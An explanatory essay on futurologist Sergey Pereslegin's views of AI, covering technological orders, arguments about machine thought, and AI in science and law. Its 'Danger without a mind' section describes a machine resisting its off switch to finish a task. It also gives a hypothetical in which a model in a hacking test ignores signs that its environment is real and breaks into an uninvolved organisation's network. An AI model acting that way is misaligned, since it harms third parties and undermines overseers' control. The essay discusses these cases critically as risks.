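# Sergey Pereslegin's views on artificial intelligence and large language models

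## Who Sergey Pereslegin is and where AI fits in the forecast

Sergey Borisovich Pereslegin is a Russian futurologist who trained as a physicist and also writes about military history and science fiction. He expects the open, globalised economy to give way to a fragmented world of closed borders and heavier state control, and he counts artificial intelligence among the technologies that world will depend on. However, he thinks present machines perform only simple intellectual tasks, do not reason and are not conscious.

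A *large language model*, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Strong AI* means a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and some authors also require consciousness. Pereslegin's doubts about strong AI concern machines with the *von Neumann architecture*, the standard computer design in which a processor carries out instructions stored in the same memory as the data.

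### From physics to forecasting

The entry *Pereslegin, S B* in Math-Net.Ru, the Steklov Mathematical Institute's publication database, lists only one paper, a 1984 work co-authored with V. A. Franke. It works out the Hamiltonian structure of the nonlinear sigma model in light-front coordinates. The model describes fields whose values lie on a curved surface. Light-front coordinates mix time with one direction of space, which can make the equations easier to handle.

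Pereslegin later worked as head of research at the Sociosoft project and director of the Knowledge Management Center at the International Research Institute of Management Problems, according to a RIA Mediabank note on a symposium called Inventing the Future. The note also describes him as a sociologist, military historian and theorist of science fiction. With several co-authors, he published *New Maps of the Future* in 2009 and a book on the philosophy of engineering in 2013.

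Much of the forecasting work appears in the Russian journal *Economic Strategies* and covers a wide range of subjects. One article treats Russian legislation as big data. Another is about how countries in the First World War replaced leaders who had proved inadequate. A third, from 2021, proposes that Olympic results can measure a state's capacity to wage war, since both depend on the same mix of resources and will. The most conventional piece, *Building a Model for Forecasting the Exchange Rate* (Ageev, Glaz'ev and colleagues, 2023), which Pereslegin co-wrote, is about the rouble.

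The wider Russian public is more likely to encounter Pereslegin as a commentator on war. His blog at the newspaper *Zavtra* had reached 75 publications by June 2026. Its recent headlines are mostly about Ukraine, Israel and the end of globalisation, and AI appears in none of them.

The evidence for Pereslegin's views on AI is uneven. The fullest account is second-hand, an undated Finnish essay by Markku Siira called *Sergei Pereslegin ja siirtymä suljettuun maailmaan* ("Sergei Pereslegin and the transition to a closed world"). Siira writes with evident sympathy and names no lecture or book as the source of particular claims. Pereslegin's own statements come from journal abstracts, most of them a paragraph long, and from newspaper interviews about war and geopolitics. One abstract, for *The Problem of Strategizing Scientific Research Development in the Russian Federation* (2017), deals directly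 with AI while dividing up scientific work. The abstracts confirm that Pereslegin thinks in terms of technological orders, but the dates of the predicted crisis, the death toll of the predicted famine and the role of AI in the new economy all rest on Siira's account.

### Technological orders and the transition crisis

The theory of history starts from the work of Nikolai Kondratiev, a Russian economist who described how the basic technologies of production are renewed in cycles of roughly 40 to 60 years. A *technological order* is a period of several decades in which the economy rests on one set of these technologies.

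In *Technological Order VI*, Pereslegin sets this idea beside Marxist ones such as the "mode of production". All of them divide the history of civilisation into stages according to how people produce things. He argues that applying such a scheme to the past is an attempt to give history a meaning, while applying it to the future is politics, because anyone who sketches new resources and a new geography of conflict has entered a struggle over markets, and very probably a war. The article is subtitled "the Space of Opportunities", but its abstract doesn't mention AI, and the closest it comes to listing opportunities is a general reference to new ways of developing society.

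In Siira's account, the fifth order was an economy of consumption, services and finance. Its political form was what Pereslegin calls the "Washington–Brussels world", which was open to commerce and free movement. That world started closing after the 2008 financial crisis, and the geopolitical tensions of the 2010s closed it further. The coronavirus pandemic then sped up this process and began the transition to the sixth order.

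The most contentious step in Pereslegin's forecast is his reading of the pandemic. He considers the virus a relatively minor threat and thinks the lockdowns mattered more, because they showed that governments could withdraw the basic freedoms of the industrial age by a single decision without an immediate crisis of legitimacy. Siira reports that he calls the pandemic above all an informational and psychological operation and uses the term "medical fascism" to mean medical justification in place of democracy. The abstract of *The Limits That Choose Us*, a 2021 article on the Club of Rome's reports, has a similar tone and describes the time as the second year of a coronavirus "infodemic".

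The facts contradict much of this. The World Health Organization estimated close to 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which is hard to reconcile with a minor threat. Most governments had also lifted their lockdowns by the end of 2022, whereas Pereslegin argues that the state of emergency hardens into a permanent structure. The evidence is consistent with the narrower observation that governments can suspend freedoms quickly and that most people will go along with it for a time.

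Pereslegin calls the period between one order and the next a transition crisis, when the old system has fallen apart and the new one does not yet exist. Such a crisis typically lasts 20 to 22 years, so this one should run until about 2042, which puts its start at around 2020. If no new "engines of civilisation" appear, such as great explorers, a new Thomas Aquinas or a new Joan of Arc, the crisis could last up to eight generations, or nearly 200 years.

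A forecast that a crisis will end either in 2042 or some time before the 2220s is hard to prove wrong. Siira does not explain where the figure of 20 to 22 years comes from, and many economists doubt that the longer Kondratiev cycles beneath it exist. The roughly two and a half centuries since the start of the Industrial Revolution have room for only four to six such cycles, a small sample for establishing a regular rhythm, let alone dating the next turn. The looser claim that a new set of technologies can reorganise trade and politics over a few decades does not depend on regular cycles and is much more plausible.

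### What AI does in the closed world

In the forecast, AI is a production technology. In the sixth order, according to Siira, it works alongside additive manufacturing, which builds objects layer by layer from a digital design, and closed production cycles. Together, they replace open global trade.

Siira does not explain how they would do so. The closest thing to an explanation comes from Ust-Kachka, a network of Russian forecasters whose 2018 results appear among Pereslegin's publications in *Economic Strategies*. Drawing on the network's materials, Dmitry Zolotarev (2026), in *Макрорегиональный мир и Россия* ("The Macro-Regional World and Russia"), describes a future of "macro-regions". Each would have to produce all the goods it needs to survive and develop under the new order, and might keep its own technical standards as a defence against outside competition. Zolotarev expects at most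 three to five of the world's twelve "geozones" to reach this position. AI could reduce the range of goods such a bloc has to import, because software could design parts and run factories alongside machines that make the parts on site. But this is an inference from the technologies, and neither Siira nor Zolotarev attributes it to Pereslegin.

AI is a difficult case for this forecast because it is currently among the products that depend most on open trade. The most advanced chips typically combine American design, Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese manufacture, and no bloc can yet reproduce that whole chain at the same level. American export controls on chips for China are a move in the direction Pereslegin expects, with governments trying to keep AI hardware inside a border. But the controls have an effect only because China still wants the foreign chips, which shows how far the sixth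 order is from running on closed cycles.

The social dangers in the forecast are large, but AI causes few of them. Borders close, surveillance deepens, and the interests of states and elites converge. Siira presents these as features of the transition and ties them to emergency rule and geopolitical conflict. AI is indirectly connected to the closed borders, as one of the things that replace trade. Siira lists growing digital surveillance among the forces that deepen the process, along with resource crises and technological competition, without mentioning AI. Nothing in Siira's summary shows Pereslegin blaming AI for new forms of surveillance, as many other writers do.

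The worst danger in Pereslegin's forecast is famine, which has no connection with AI. He thinks it is at least as serious a threat as war during the crisis years and might kill 4 to 5 billion people. In his account, green energy policy has reduced the energy available for making fertiliser, and the culling of livestock has reduced the supply of manure. Harvests then fall, social structures decay, and the decay deepens the hunger.

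The number is more than half of humanity. By common estimates, about half of the world's people eat food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, so a toll on that scale would require the fertiliser industry to nearly disappear, and for long enough that nobody could rebuild it. More expensive energy can cut fertiliser output and raise food prices, but Siira reports no argument for the several further steps needed to reach 4 billion deaths.

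Pereslegin is also reluctant to give new technology the main role in war. Asked in the interview *Дымовая завеса Запада* ("The West's Smokescreen"; Pereslegin, 2026) whether the mass use of drones has changed the character of the fighting in Ukraine, he says the character has stayed practically the same and only the effectiveness of the strikes has changed.

### How the forecasts are made, and whether anyone can check them

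Forecasters at Ust-Kachka distinguish between long-term forecasts, which extend present trends, and strategic forecasts, which identify qualitative changes and the branching points where someone must make a decision. Zolotarev illustrates the difference with a forecasters' anecdote about London in 1911. The country's best mathematicians supposedly predicted that within 30 years every second resident would own a horse-drawn carriage and manure would threaten to cover the streets. With a strategic forecast, they would have predicted that tractors and tanks were about to replace the horse. They could then have used a long-term forecast to calculate how many tractors and tanks the state would need.

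For strategic forecasts, Pereslegin uses PEST analysis, a common planning method that sorts events into political, economic, social and technological. The abstract of *PEST-Analysis for the Years 2014–2024* describes his version, which he calls a semantic model. It works with events, whereas a budget model works with figures. The analyst starts with events that have happened and draws a tree of their consequences, beginning with what will certainly follow and then branching into several further developments, one of which will follow with some probability. The trees cover the world, the country and the region. As time passes, the analyst compares the network of forecast events with the network of actual ones and decides whether each new event belongs to an existing branch, needs a new branch, or is an "imitation", an event with a "non-physical character". Later events have to confirm that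 an event is an imitation.

This is a sensible enough way to organise thought about the future, and comparing the forecast with what happened is more than many futurologists attempt. But it is flawed as a test. An event that no branch included should count as a miss, but the analyst can add a branch or declare the event unreal, and the abstract contains no rule for when either move counts against the forecast. For example, in another *Zavtra* interview, *ЕС не готов к войне с Россией* ("The EU Is Not Ready for War with Russia"), Pereslegin takes Elon Musk's return to American politics as confirmation of his earlier suggestion that Musk had never left. On that reading Musk's absence was staged, so both the departure and the return fit the theory.

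*Strategic Expert Community Ust-Kachka — 2018* claims in its journal abstract that, according to "a number of leading Russian experts", the network's method has produced "a very high percentage of coincidences" between forecast and fact. The abstract doesn't give the percentage, list the forecasts or identify who compared them with events.

Nobody appears to have published a scored record of Pereslegin's forecasts, or of the network's. Such a record would need predictions with deadlines, probabilities and a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether each had come true. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over all the predictions, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% probability scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A prediction made only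 "with some probability" can't be scored this way until someone gives it a number.

A single forecast is weak evidence, but one example is useful. In 2020 Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet hostile to the Kremlin, reported Pereslegin's warning that Russia would follow the Europe of the 1930s towards fascism. According to the report, he compared Russia's economic decline to the one after 1929, when most European economies shrank by 28 to 30%, and said the two were about the same size. Russian output fell by about 3% in 2020. Whether the political part of the forecast came true is debatable, but the economic premise was wrong by a factor of nearly ten.

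It is also unclear how far Pereslegin would accept such a test. According to Siira, he believes that historical reality behaves somewhat like quantum mechanics, so two contradictory interpretations can be true at once, and he therefore aims to open up perspectives rather than prove his claims. Siira treats the whole theory as provocative interpretation, not strict empirical forecasting. That position is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with the journal's boast, since a high rate of matches means something only if a forecast can also fail. Some of the output could clearly fail. A model of the rouble's exchange rate can be checked against the daily rate, and the forecasters Zolotarev describes include a date in their name for the global war they expect, "War 2032/34".

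## Whether present machines can think, and whether that decides the danger

According to Siira, Pereslegin denies that machines with today's von Neumann architecture could ever reach human-level intelligence, let alone consciousness. This is his most definite claim about AI, and it has no date attached. Readers can examine it without waiting until 2042, because it depends on an argument about what such machines can do in principle.

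### Three levels and a clever child

The claim is part of a ranking. *Artificial intelligence*, the lowest level, can carry out simple intellectual tasks. *Artificial reason*, the next level, would produce new knowledge, and *artificial consciousness*, the level above that, would create a different kind of knowledge. Pereslegin thinks only artificial intelligence exists. These names are translated from Siira's Finnish, and the distinctions between the Russian terms may be slightly different.

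"Simple" tasks include more than the word suggests. In the 2017 abstract on scientific research, Pereslegin already credits AI with beating people at problems that come down to processing large amounts of data. The abstract on PEST analysis allows that in some simple cases a computer program could replace the analyst in fitting a new event into the forecast. In 2017 he says that "modern" AI cannot tell the important from the unimportant, or the new from the merely different. This leaves open the possibility of a later machine that can do both, and the word "never" comes only from Siira.

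A defender of Pereslegin could build a good case on the ability to judge importance. Alexander Fleming came back from holiday in 1928 and found mould on a culture plate, which was spoiled by ordinary laboratory standards. He saw that the clear ring around the mould mattered, and this led to penicillin. A system that has learned from existing texts what people find important may be unable to recognise importance that nobody has written about yet. It may also have no reason to look, since nothing is at stake for it.

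Pereslegin calls the human gift *quantum thinking*, in which distant meanings intertwine and become an insight. He says machines can't do this. He compares current AI to a brilliant child of six or seven who remembers everything but always needs a person to give its activity meaning.

The comparison fairly describes how most people first used chatbots, by typing a request that the model answered. But it is an odd choice for Pereslegin, because real children of that age are conscious and invent purposes all day long. They also grow up, whereas the von Neumann claim implies that the machine won't. And a language model doesn't remember everything. Training leaves a compressed trace of the text in the network's numerical settings, which is why a model can recite a famous poem and still cite a book that doesn't exist.

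The physicist A. D. Panov draws a distinction that fits the idea better. In a 2018 talk at a conference on the Roerichs' philosophy and science, *Перспективы искусственного интеллекта и теорема Пенроуза* ("Prospects for Artificial Intelligence and Penrose's Theorem"), he defines artificial intelligence as an autonomous device capable of intellectual activity, and "instrumental intelligence" as human intelligence using tools such as calculators, databases, books, or pencil and paper. If a person must always supply the meaning, today's AI is one of these tools. But the distinction has become harder to apply, because software agents can now work for hours on one instruction and choose the intermediate steps on their own.

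### Whether the computer's design is the obstacle

Siira says that Pereslegin's case against the von Neumann machine rests on information theory, but reports only the conclusion. The journal abstracts don't give the argument either. We can only ask what sort of argument could support the conclusion, without assuming that Pereslegin uses it.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that reads a description of any other computing machine and then imitates it step by step. Ordinary computers are physical versions of this universal machine, except that their memory is limited. With enough memory and time, they can carry out any *computable* process, meaning any process that a finite list of instructions can describe. The layout of the hardware affects a computer's speed and electricity use, but not which functions it can compute.

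Large language models are an everyday example. In theory, a neural network consists of simple connected units working in parallel, with no central processor or separate memory. But engineers run it on digital chips by storing the connection strengths as numbers and doing the multiplications in batches.

The architecture is an obstacle, then, only if human thought involves something that no program can reproduce, even approximately. If the brain obeys computable laws, a large enough computer could simulate it, and the simulation would answer questions and solve problems as the brain does, though it might be absurdly slow. A conventional machine spends much of its time and energy moving data between memory and processor, while the brain runs on about 20 watts, so other designs may well prove more efficient. But that wouldn't show that a conventional machine could never think.

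Information theory does contain one result that looks like the missing argument. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a program p working on data d prints x, then

K(x) ≤ K(p, d) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p, d or x. Roughly, a deterministic computer can't put out more information than its program and data already contained. It is tempting to conclude that it can't produce new knowledge.

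The conclusion doesn't follow. The inequality applies to every computable process, so it would also limit a computable brain. A machine can also take in new data, such as readings from a laboratory instrument. And information in this sense isn't knowledge. A thousand coin tosses yield about a thousand bits of new information but teach nobody anything. Pythagoras's theorem adds very little information to Euclid's axioms, since a short program could reach it by listing everything the axioms imply, but people still had to discover it. Whether AI produces new knowledge has to be settled by evidence, and there is a lot of it in the mathematics of 2026.

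Quantum thinking, if Pereslegin means it literally, wouldn't take the brain beyond the limits of computation either. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and an ordinary computer can simulate n of them by keeping track of 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 qubits that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the simulation is hopeless in practice. But with unlimited memory and time, an ordinary computer can compute every function that a quantum computer can, as the physicist David Deutsch noted in 1985 when he described a universal quantum computer. A brain that used quantum effects might still solve some problems much faster than a conventional machine.

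The brain probably doesn't use quantum effects in this way. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the relevant quantum states in the brain would break down within 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neurons work on a scale of thousandths of a second or longer. Defenders of quantum theories of the brain recalculated and got about a ten-thousandth of a second at most, which is still too short.

Pereslegin more likely means the term as a metaphor, since he also uses quantum mechanics to describe history. In that case it names an ability, and researchers would have to test whether machines have it. In *Best Humans Still Outperform Artificial Intelligence in a Creative Divergent Thinking Task* (2023), Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a rope or a pencil. They measured how distant each answer was in meaning from the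 object, and human judges rated the answers for creativity. The chatbots did better than people on average, but the best human answers matched or beat theirs. Finding a new use for a rope is far from a scientific insight, but it does involve joining distant meanings.

### Penrose's argument from mathematics

The physicist Roger Penrose made the best-known attempt to show that human thought goes beyond computation, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The philosopher J. R. Lucas had published an earlier version of the argument in 1961. Both versions start from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is about formal systems, or sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. Gödel showed that if a formal system F is consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic, we can construct a sentence, G(F), that is true but that F can't prove.

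Penrose supposes, for the sake of argument, that some such F captures everything mathematicians could ever establish for certain. Mathematicians trust their own methods, so they know that F is consistent and can therefore see that G(F) is true. But F can't prove G(F), so the mathematicians have established something that F doesn't capture, which contradicts the supposition. Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding isn't a computation. He looks for its source in a still unknown physics that would join quantum mechanics to gravity. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff locate the process in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside brain cells.

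Most logicians reject the argument, usually because it assumes mathematicians know that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, but F can prove this conditional too. To get ahead of the machine, mathematicians would have to know that F is consistent, not just trust that it is. Gottlob Frege trusted the system on which he meant to found arithmetic until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it in 1902. The philosopher Hilary Putnam added that a program capturing human mathematical ability might be far too long for anyone to survey, in which case nobody could recognise it as their own or see that it was consistent.

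Penrose answers that individual slips don't matter, because mathematicians can recognise and correct them, and his argument concerns what they could establish in principle. *Shadows of the Mind* also contains a revised argument, in which mathematicians only have to suppose that they are F and work out what would follow. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the problem is the assumption that people can know their own reasoning is sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoning is computable, so the contradiction is not evidence that the mind isn't a computer.

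Even a successful version of Penrose's argument would support a different conclusion from Pereslegin's. It would imply that no machine that merely runs a program, even a quantum computer, can have human understanding, so the limitation would not be specific to the von Neumann design. It would also not rule out understanding in a machine built to use the new physics. No source connects Pereslegin with Penrose, though Panov's talk shows that the argument was discussed in Russia. In the 2018 version of the talk, four years before ChatGPT appeared, Panov concluded that nothing at the time pointed to strong AI in any foreseeable future. He had given a first version in about 2012.

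### Intelligence and consciousness

Pereslegin's claim covers both intelligence and consciousness, which need separate treatment. Most AI researchers use "intelligence" to mean what a system can do, so tests of behaviour can in principle settle whether a machine is intelligent. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, and a machine might pass every behavioural test without having any experience. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and he saw no reason to think that a simulated mind would be a real one. Functionalists, who think that a mind consists in how a system processes information, whatever the system is made of, reply that thinking is more like arithmetic than rain, because a simulated addition is still an addition.

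The von Neumann claim has more support when applied to consciousness. *Integrated information theory*, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how far the causal workings of a whole system go beyond those of its separate parts. Φ depends on the system's physical wiring, not its program. Tononi and Christof Koch therefore argued in 2015 that a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect simulation of a human brain, whereas a machine wired like a brain might have a good deal.

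This is an argument from information that singles out the standard architecture, and it closely matches Siira's description. However, no source says that Pereslegin holds the theory, which is very controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that it gives a high Φ to simple grids of logic gates that do nothing intelligent, and Tononi accepted that such grids would be conscious. Even if the theory is right, it supports only half of the claim, because under it an unconscious computer could be as intelligent as any human.

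Pereslegin may not accept this separation. In his ranking, he defines artificial consciousness by the different kind of knowledge it would create, so a conscious machine should be recognisable from its results. The idea would be testable if he had described this knowledge, but Siira gives no example of it.

### Danger without a mind

Siira doesn't report Pereslegin concluding that a machine without a mind can't act against people. In Siira's account, Pereslegin neither warns about AI acting against people's wishes nor dismisses the possibility, and the subject doesn't come up in the journal abstracts.

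Other sceptics do take a version of this step. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a neuroscientist and an AI researcher, argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the urge to dominate comes from a survival instinct, which evolution gave to animals and which nobody needs to build into a machine. On this view, a machine can be intelligent without being ambitious, contrary to films about robot uprisings.

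On the opposing view, a machine can be dangerous without ambition. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they can't interrupt in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Such a machine selects actions by how well they serve its assigned goal, and anything the goal leaves out doesn't affect the choice. A more capable machine finds more ways to reach the goal, including some that its users would have forbidden if they had thought of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about survival. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has switched it off, so resisting the off switch can help it complete the errand even if it has no instinct to stay alive.

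Suppose a company tests how well an AI model can break into computer systems. The testers tell the model that everything it can reach is simulated, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. The model finds signs that its surroundings are real but gives them little weight, carries on with the task and breaks into the network of an organisation that has no part in the test. Explaining the break-in does not require assuming that the model is conscious or has purposes of its own.

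A sceptic can reasonably reply that, in this example, people chose the task, told the model that the targets were simulated, and misconfigured the network. In Pereslegin's comparison, the adults gave the child's activity a false meaning and the child acted on it. The remedy would be closer supervision and properly sealed test environments, with no need for a theory of rebellious machines.

This seems right as an account of responsibility, but it doesn't make the danger smaller. Nobody in the example asked the model to attack a real organisation, and a careful person who believed the task was an exercise would probably stop to check once the evidence suggested otherwise. People who hand over tasks will always leave something out or get some of the conditions wrong, and the resulting harm depends mostly on what the machine can do and what it has access to. Deliberate misuse doesn't require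 a machine with a mind either, and software that understands nothing could run the surveillance in Pereslegin's closed world.

The three levels are therefore less reassuring than they might seem. If breaking into an organisation's network is more than a simple intellectual task, any machine that does it has gone beyond the lowest level, the only one Pereslegin thinks exists. If it is a simple task, a machine at that level can do real damage.

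## What is left for people in research, work and education

If present machines stay on the lowest of Pereslegin's three levels, work that needs new knowledge should remain with people. He applied this reasoning to science in *The Problem of Strategizing Scientific Research Development in the Russian Federation*. The references in the later *Cognitive Limits of Scientific Thinking* list him as its sole author and date it to the first 2017 issue of *Economic Strategies*. A few months later, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, so "modern" AI in the article means something much weaker than the systems of 2026.

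### Study, research and investigation

The article is about how the Russian state should plan science under a 2014 law on strategic planning. Pereslegin wants to separate the "human" components of scientific work from the "inhuman" ones, and sorts the work into three kinds.

*Study* covers any problem that a scientist can solve by turning "BigData" into "DeepData". The abstract defines neither term, but in *Российское законодательство как BigData* ("Russian Legislation as BigData", 2018) Pereslegin describes DeepData as something people create to work with other people and organise their interactions. Study therefore seems to mean making a mass of raw records usable. Sorting millions of telescope images by galaxy type would probably count.

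*Research* means creating something new that has no obvious predecessors. *Investigation* means looking for other ways of doing science, including a change of scientific paradigm and what he calls "post-Baconian" knowledge. The name refers to the philosopher Francis Bacon, who argued that science should rest on observation and experiment.

In 2017, Pereslegin thought that AI was already better than people at studying. He reserved research for people, partly because it "goes beyond the Turing test". In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if a judge who exchanges written messages with it can't tell it from a person. His reason is weak because the test measures how well a machine imitates a person in conversation, and a machine could fail it and still discover a theorem.

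His better reason concerns telling the new from the merely different and the important from the unimportant. It contains two claims, one about creating new things and one about judging them, and a machine might be able to create new things without being able to judge them.

### Creating something new

In March 2016, before Pereslegin's article appeared, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its 37th move surprised the professional commentators. AlphaGo calculated a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play it. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so finding the move may count as a very good search among legal moves rather than as research.

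A result in mathematics is harder to dismiss. The *cap set problem* asks for the largest set of points with no three on a line in an n-dimensional grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. A line that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. In December 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published FunSearch, a system that had found such a set with 512 points in eight dimensions. The largest that mathematicians had found before had 496.

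FunSearch used a large language model to write short computer programs that build such sets. A separate program checked and scored each set, and the language model used the best programs as the starting point for its next attempts. People chose the problem, wrote the checking program and supplied an outline of the code. The model filled in the part that decides which points to add first.

In May 2025 the same company announced AlphaEvolve, a successor that can rewrite much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2×2 matrices using seven multiplications, so applying it twice to multiply 4×4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49.

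A defender of Pereslegin could answer that mathematicians had already asked these questions and found slightly worse answers. But almost all human mathematics has such predecessors, and Pereslegin's definition rules out only obvious ones. If the step from 496 points to 512 had been obvious, specialists would have made it long ago.

Mathematics is the easiest field for such machines, because a computer can check a finished proof. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve don't show that AI can do equally original work in biology or history, where no program can check a new idea. But Pereslegin's statement has no exception for mathematics, and it no longer holds there.

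### Judging what matters

FunSearch is not evidence against the second claim, because people did the judging. In 2007 the mathematician Terence Tao had called the cap set problem perhaps his favourite open question, and the checking program defined exactly what counted as an improvement.

Judging importance is also harder to test than creating something new, because nobody can write a program that scores it and experts are an unreliable standard. Gregor Mendel published the pea experiments that founded genetics in 1866, but biologists largely ignored them until 1900. If a machine had been tested in 1866 on whether it agreed with the experts, it would have scored well by overlooking Mendel's discovery.

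A fairer test would have machines and scientists rank new papers, then compare both rankings with how other researchers regarded the papers ten or twenty years later. Until somebody runs such a test, the claim about judgement remains plausible but unproven. The claim about creating new things has a counterexample.

Pereslegin thought that a machine which couldn't recognise importance couldn't create anything new either. He was wrong to treat these as one ability. When a problem is famous, people have already judged that it matters, and the machine needs only a way to tell whether an attempt has improved on the last one. This is fairly close to the idea, in Siira's account, that people must give the machine's activity its meaning.

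That division of labour may not be stable. Searching for a long proof requires repeated decisions about which partial results to pursue, and AlphaGo made similar decisions when it estimated which positions were worth exploring further. A machine can therefore judge what matters for a given goal, at least in a game. Pereslegin had in mind something closer to choosing the goal, or noticing which of several findings a reader would care about.

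### The Leibniz limit

Pereslegin also thinks science is running into the limits of human thinking. *Cognitive Limits of Scientific Thinking* defines the *Leibniz limit* as the inability of human thinking to accommodate all scientific knowledge. The philosopher and mathematician G. W. Leibniz, who died in 1716, is reputed to be the last person who "knew everything".

*Сплетённый мир* ("The Interwoven World") gives a fuller explanation. It is a summary of a report to the Club of Rome that Pereslegin and five co-authors presented at a Moscow conference in February 2023. By their count, science had split into tens of thousands of disciplines by the end of the twentieth century, and hundreds of thousands of people now each hold only a piece of its knowledge. The pieces sometimes contradict each other. For example, palaeoanthropologists trace early human migrations across territory that specialists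 in ancient glaciers say was entirely under ice at the time.

The authors give AI a limited role here. They think it could organize all scientific knowledge into a database on which further research would build, but they add that classifying knowledge is not the same as assembling it into one picture. They believe that people can in principle overcome the Leibniz limit, but they don't say that AI is the way to do it.

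This seems both too cautious about AI and too optimistic. The limit comes from the size of a human mind, and a language model trained on the literature of every discipline doesn't have that limit. Such a model could find contradictions at scale, such as a migration route that crosses an ice sheet, but deciding which discipline is wrong would take new field evidence. The authors also worry that scientists who can't retrace the history of every discipline will copy its errors, and a model trained on the same publications could copy them faster.

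Computers may be making the limit worse. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, will be all one colour. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. Other computers can check it, so mathematicians can trust it without understanding it. An AI that routinely produced such proofs would give science a growing stock of results that no person could follow.

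Pereslegin and his co-authors consider another limit more serious, which they call the *Hodgson limit*. A science reaches it when it tries to answer every question about its own foundations and produces paradoxes. Their main example comes from physics around 1900, when accepted theory implied that a hot body should radiate ever more energy as the wavelength got shorter, with no upper bound. Max Planck avoided this result by supposing that energy comes in separate portions called quanta. In their view, this corrected the calculation but led to a theory that undermines the idea of exact measurement on which Baconian science depends.

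The authors think overcoming this limit requires a new paradigm, so it would presumably be a task for investigation. But their example counts against this view, because physicists got through the crisis by ordinary empirical means. Planck's formula matched the measurements, and experiments have supported quantum theory ever since. The results from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve don't point to a new paradigm either, since anyone can check them with ordinary arithmetic and algebra.

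### What is left for lawyers

Pereslegin's most detailed forecast about a profession concerns lawyers, and it predates ChatGPT by four years. In the 2018 article on legislation, he counts 14 levels of Russian legal acts and estimates a total of 200,000 to 250,000 acts, many of them conflicting. He sees no hope that the courts will resolve the contradictions within the lifetime of human civilisation. He proposes putting all the acts into one structured database and building an AI to work with it.

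Pereslegin says that, "in a first approximation", this digital law would need no lawyers, because AI would do the work better. A user could give the AI a result to achieve, whereas human lawyers would spend their time proving that it was impossible. He says the AI would be able to get round the law, and he counts this as an advantage in a system whose rules block almost any activity. It is odd to welcome this without reservation, because an AI that can get round an obstructive rule on building permits can also get round a rule that protects people from unsafe buildings.

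He then partly takes the forecast back. He argues that AI can't properly define a legal "subject" because it isn't a person, at least at its present stage. It would treat law as a set of permitted and forbidden links between objects, arranged to maximise some measure such as economic output. Pereslegin is therefore interested in pairing AI with highly qualified lawyers, who would contribute knowledge of how people deal with each other. He doesn't estimate how many lawyers such teams would employ, though he expects a huge number to lose their jobs.

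In a note at the end of the article, he goes further and writes that mass unemployment is inevitable whether a country digitises or moves to the sixth technological order, and that lawyers won't be the worst affected group. He treats the sixth order here as an alternative to digitisation, which is hard to reconcile with Siira's account of AI as one of that order's main technologies. The 2023 paper lists AI and human–machine systems first among the technologies for the sixth and seventh orders, so he may have changed his mind.

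Mass unemployment had not arrived by the end of 2026, but the forecast gave no date. AI could also do a task better than people without causing mass unemployment. If legal advice became very cheap, people might ask for much more of it, and lawyers would do some of the extra work.

A worked example in the article suggests what people would do in a human–machine team. Pereslegin fills in a trial database entry for the law on strategic planning. Besides the law's number and level, the entry has to state who gains from it, who loses and why Russia needs it. These questions require a judgement of what matters, and he answers them himself. He finds that nobody directly gains or loses, though the law might burden the officials who have to write all the forecasts and strategies it requires.

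The example also shows problems in the law. The law defines a macro-region as two or more "strategically homogeneous" regions, and Pereslegin notes that a machine would need that phrase defined too. The law also conflicts with another federal law of the same rank. When two rules contradict each other, he would usually keep both and add a third that balances them. Somebody then has to decide whether the balance is acceptable, which can't be done using only a measure such as economic output.

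Pereslegin expected machines to process the data while people had the new ideas. In the survey, ideas seem to be accumulating faster than people can test them. Khanna, Putterman and Song also put their effort into checking and explaining what a machine had generated. People still have work to do in these cases, but much of it isn't coming up with new ideas, which Pereslegin considered a human prerogative.

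### The loss of a monopoly

In the 2023 paper, Pereslegin and his co-authors describe darker effects of AI on people than any in Siira's summary. They call AI a *super-challenge*, meaning a challenge that every person and community faces and nobody can ignore or remove. They say the only one until now has been death. They list AI's local effects as unemployment, the loss of professional skills, the collapse of personal identity in the digital world and a fall in the status of people in many occupations, including managers, soldiers and scientists.

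They think the main effect is that humanity loses its monopoly on reason. They write that death puts our existence in doubt, while AI puts its meaning in doubt. This is hard to reconcile with the ranking in which artificial reason doesn't exist yet. The authors may be thinking of future machines, since they place the new super-challenge within about twenty years, or the co-authors may be less sceptical than Pereslegin. Siira's essay is undated, so it's unclear whether this view came before or after the one in it.

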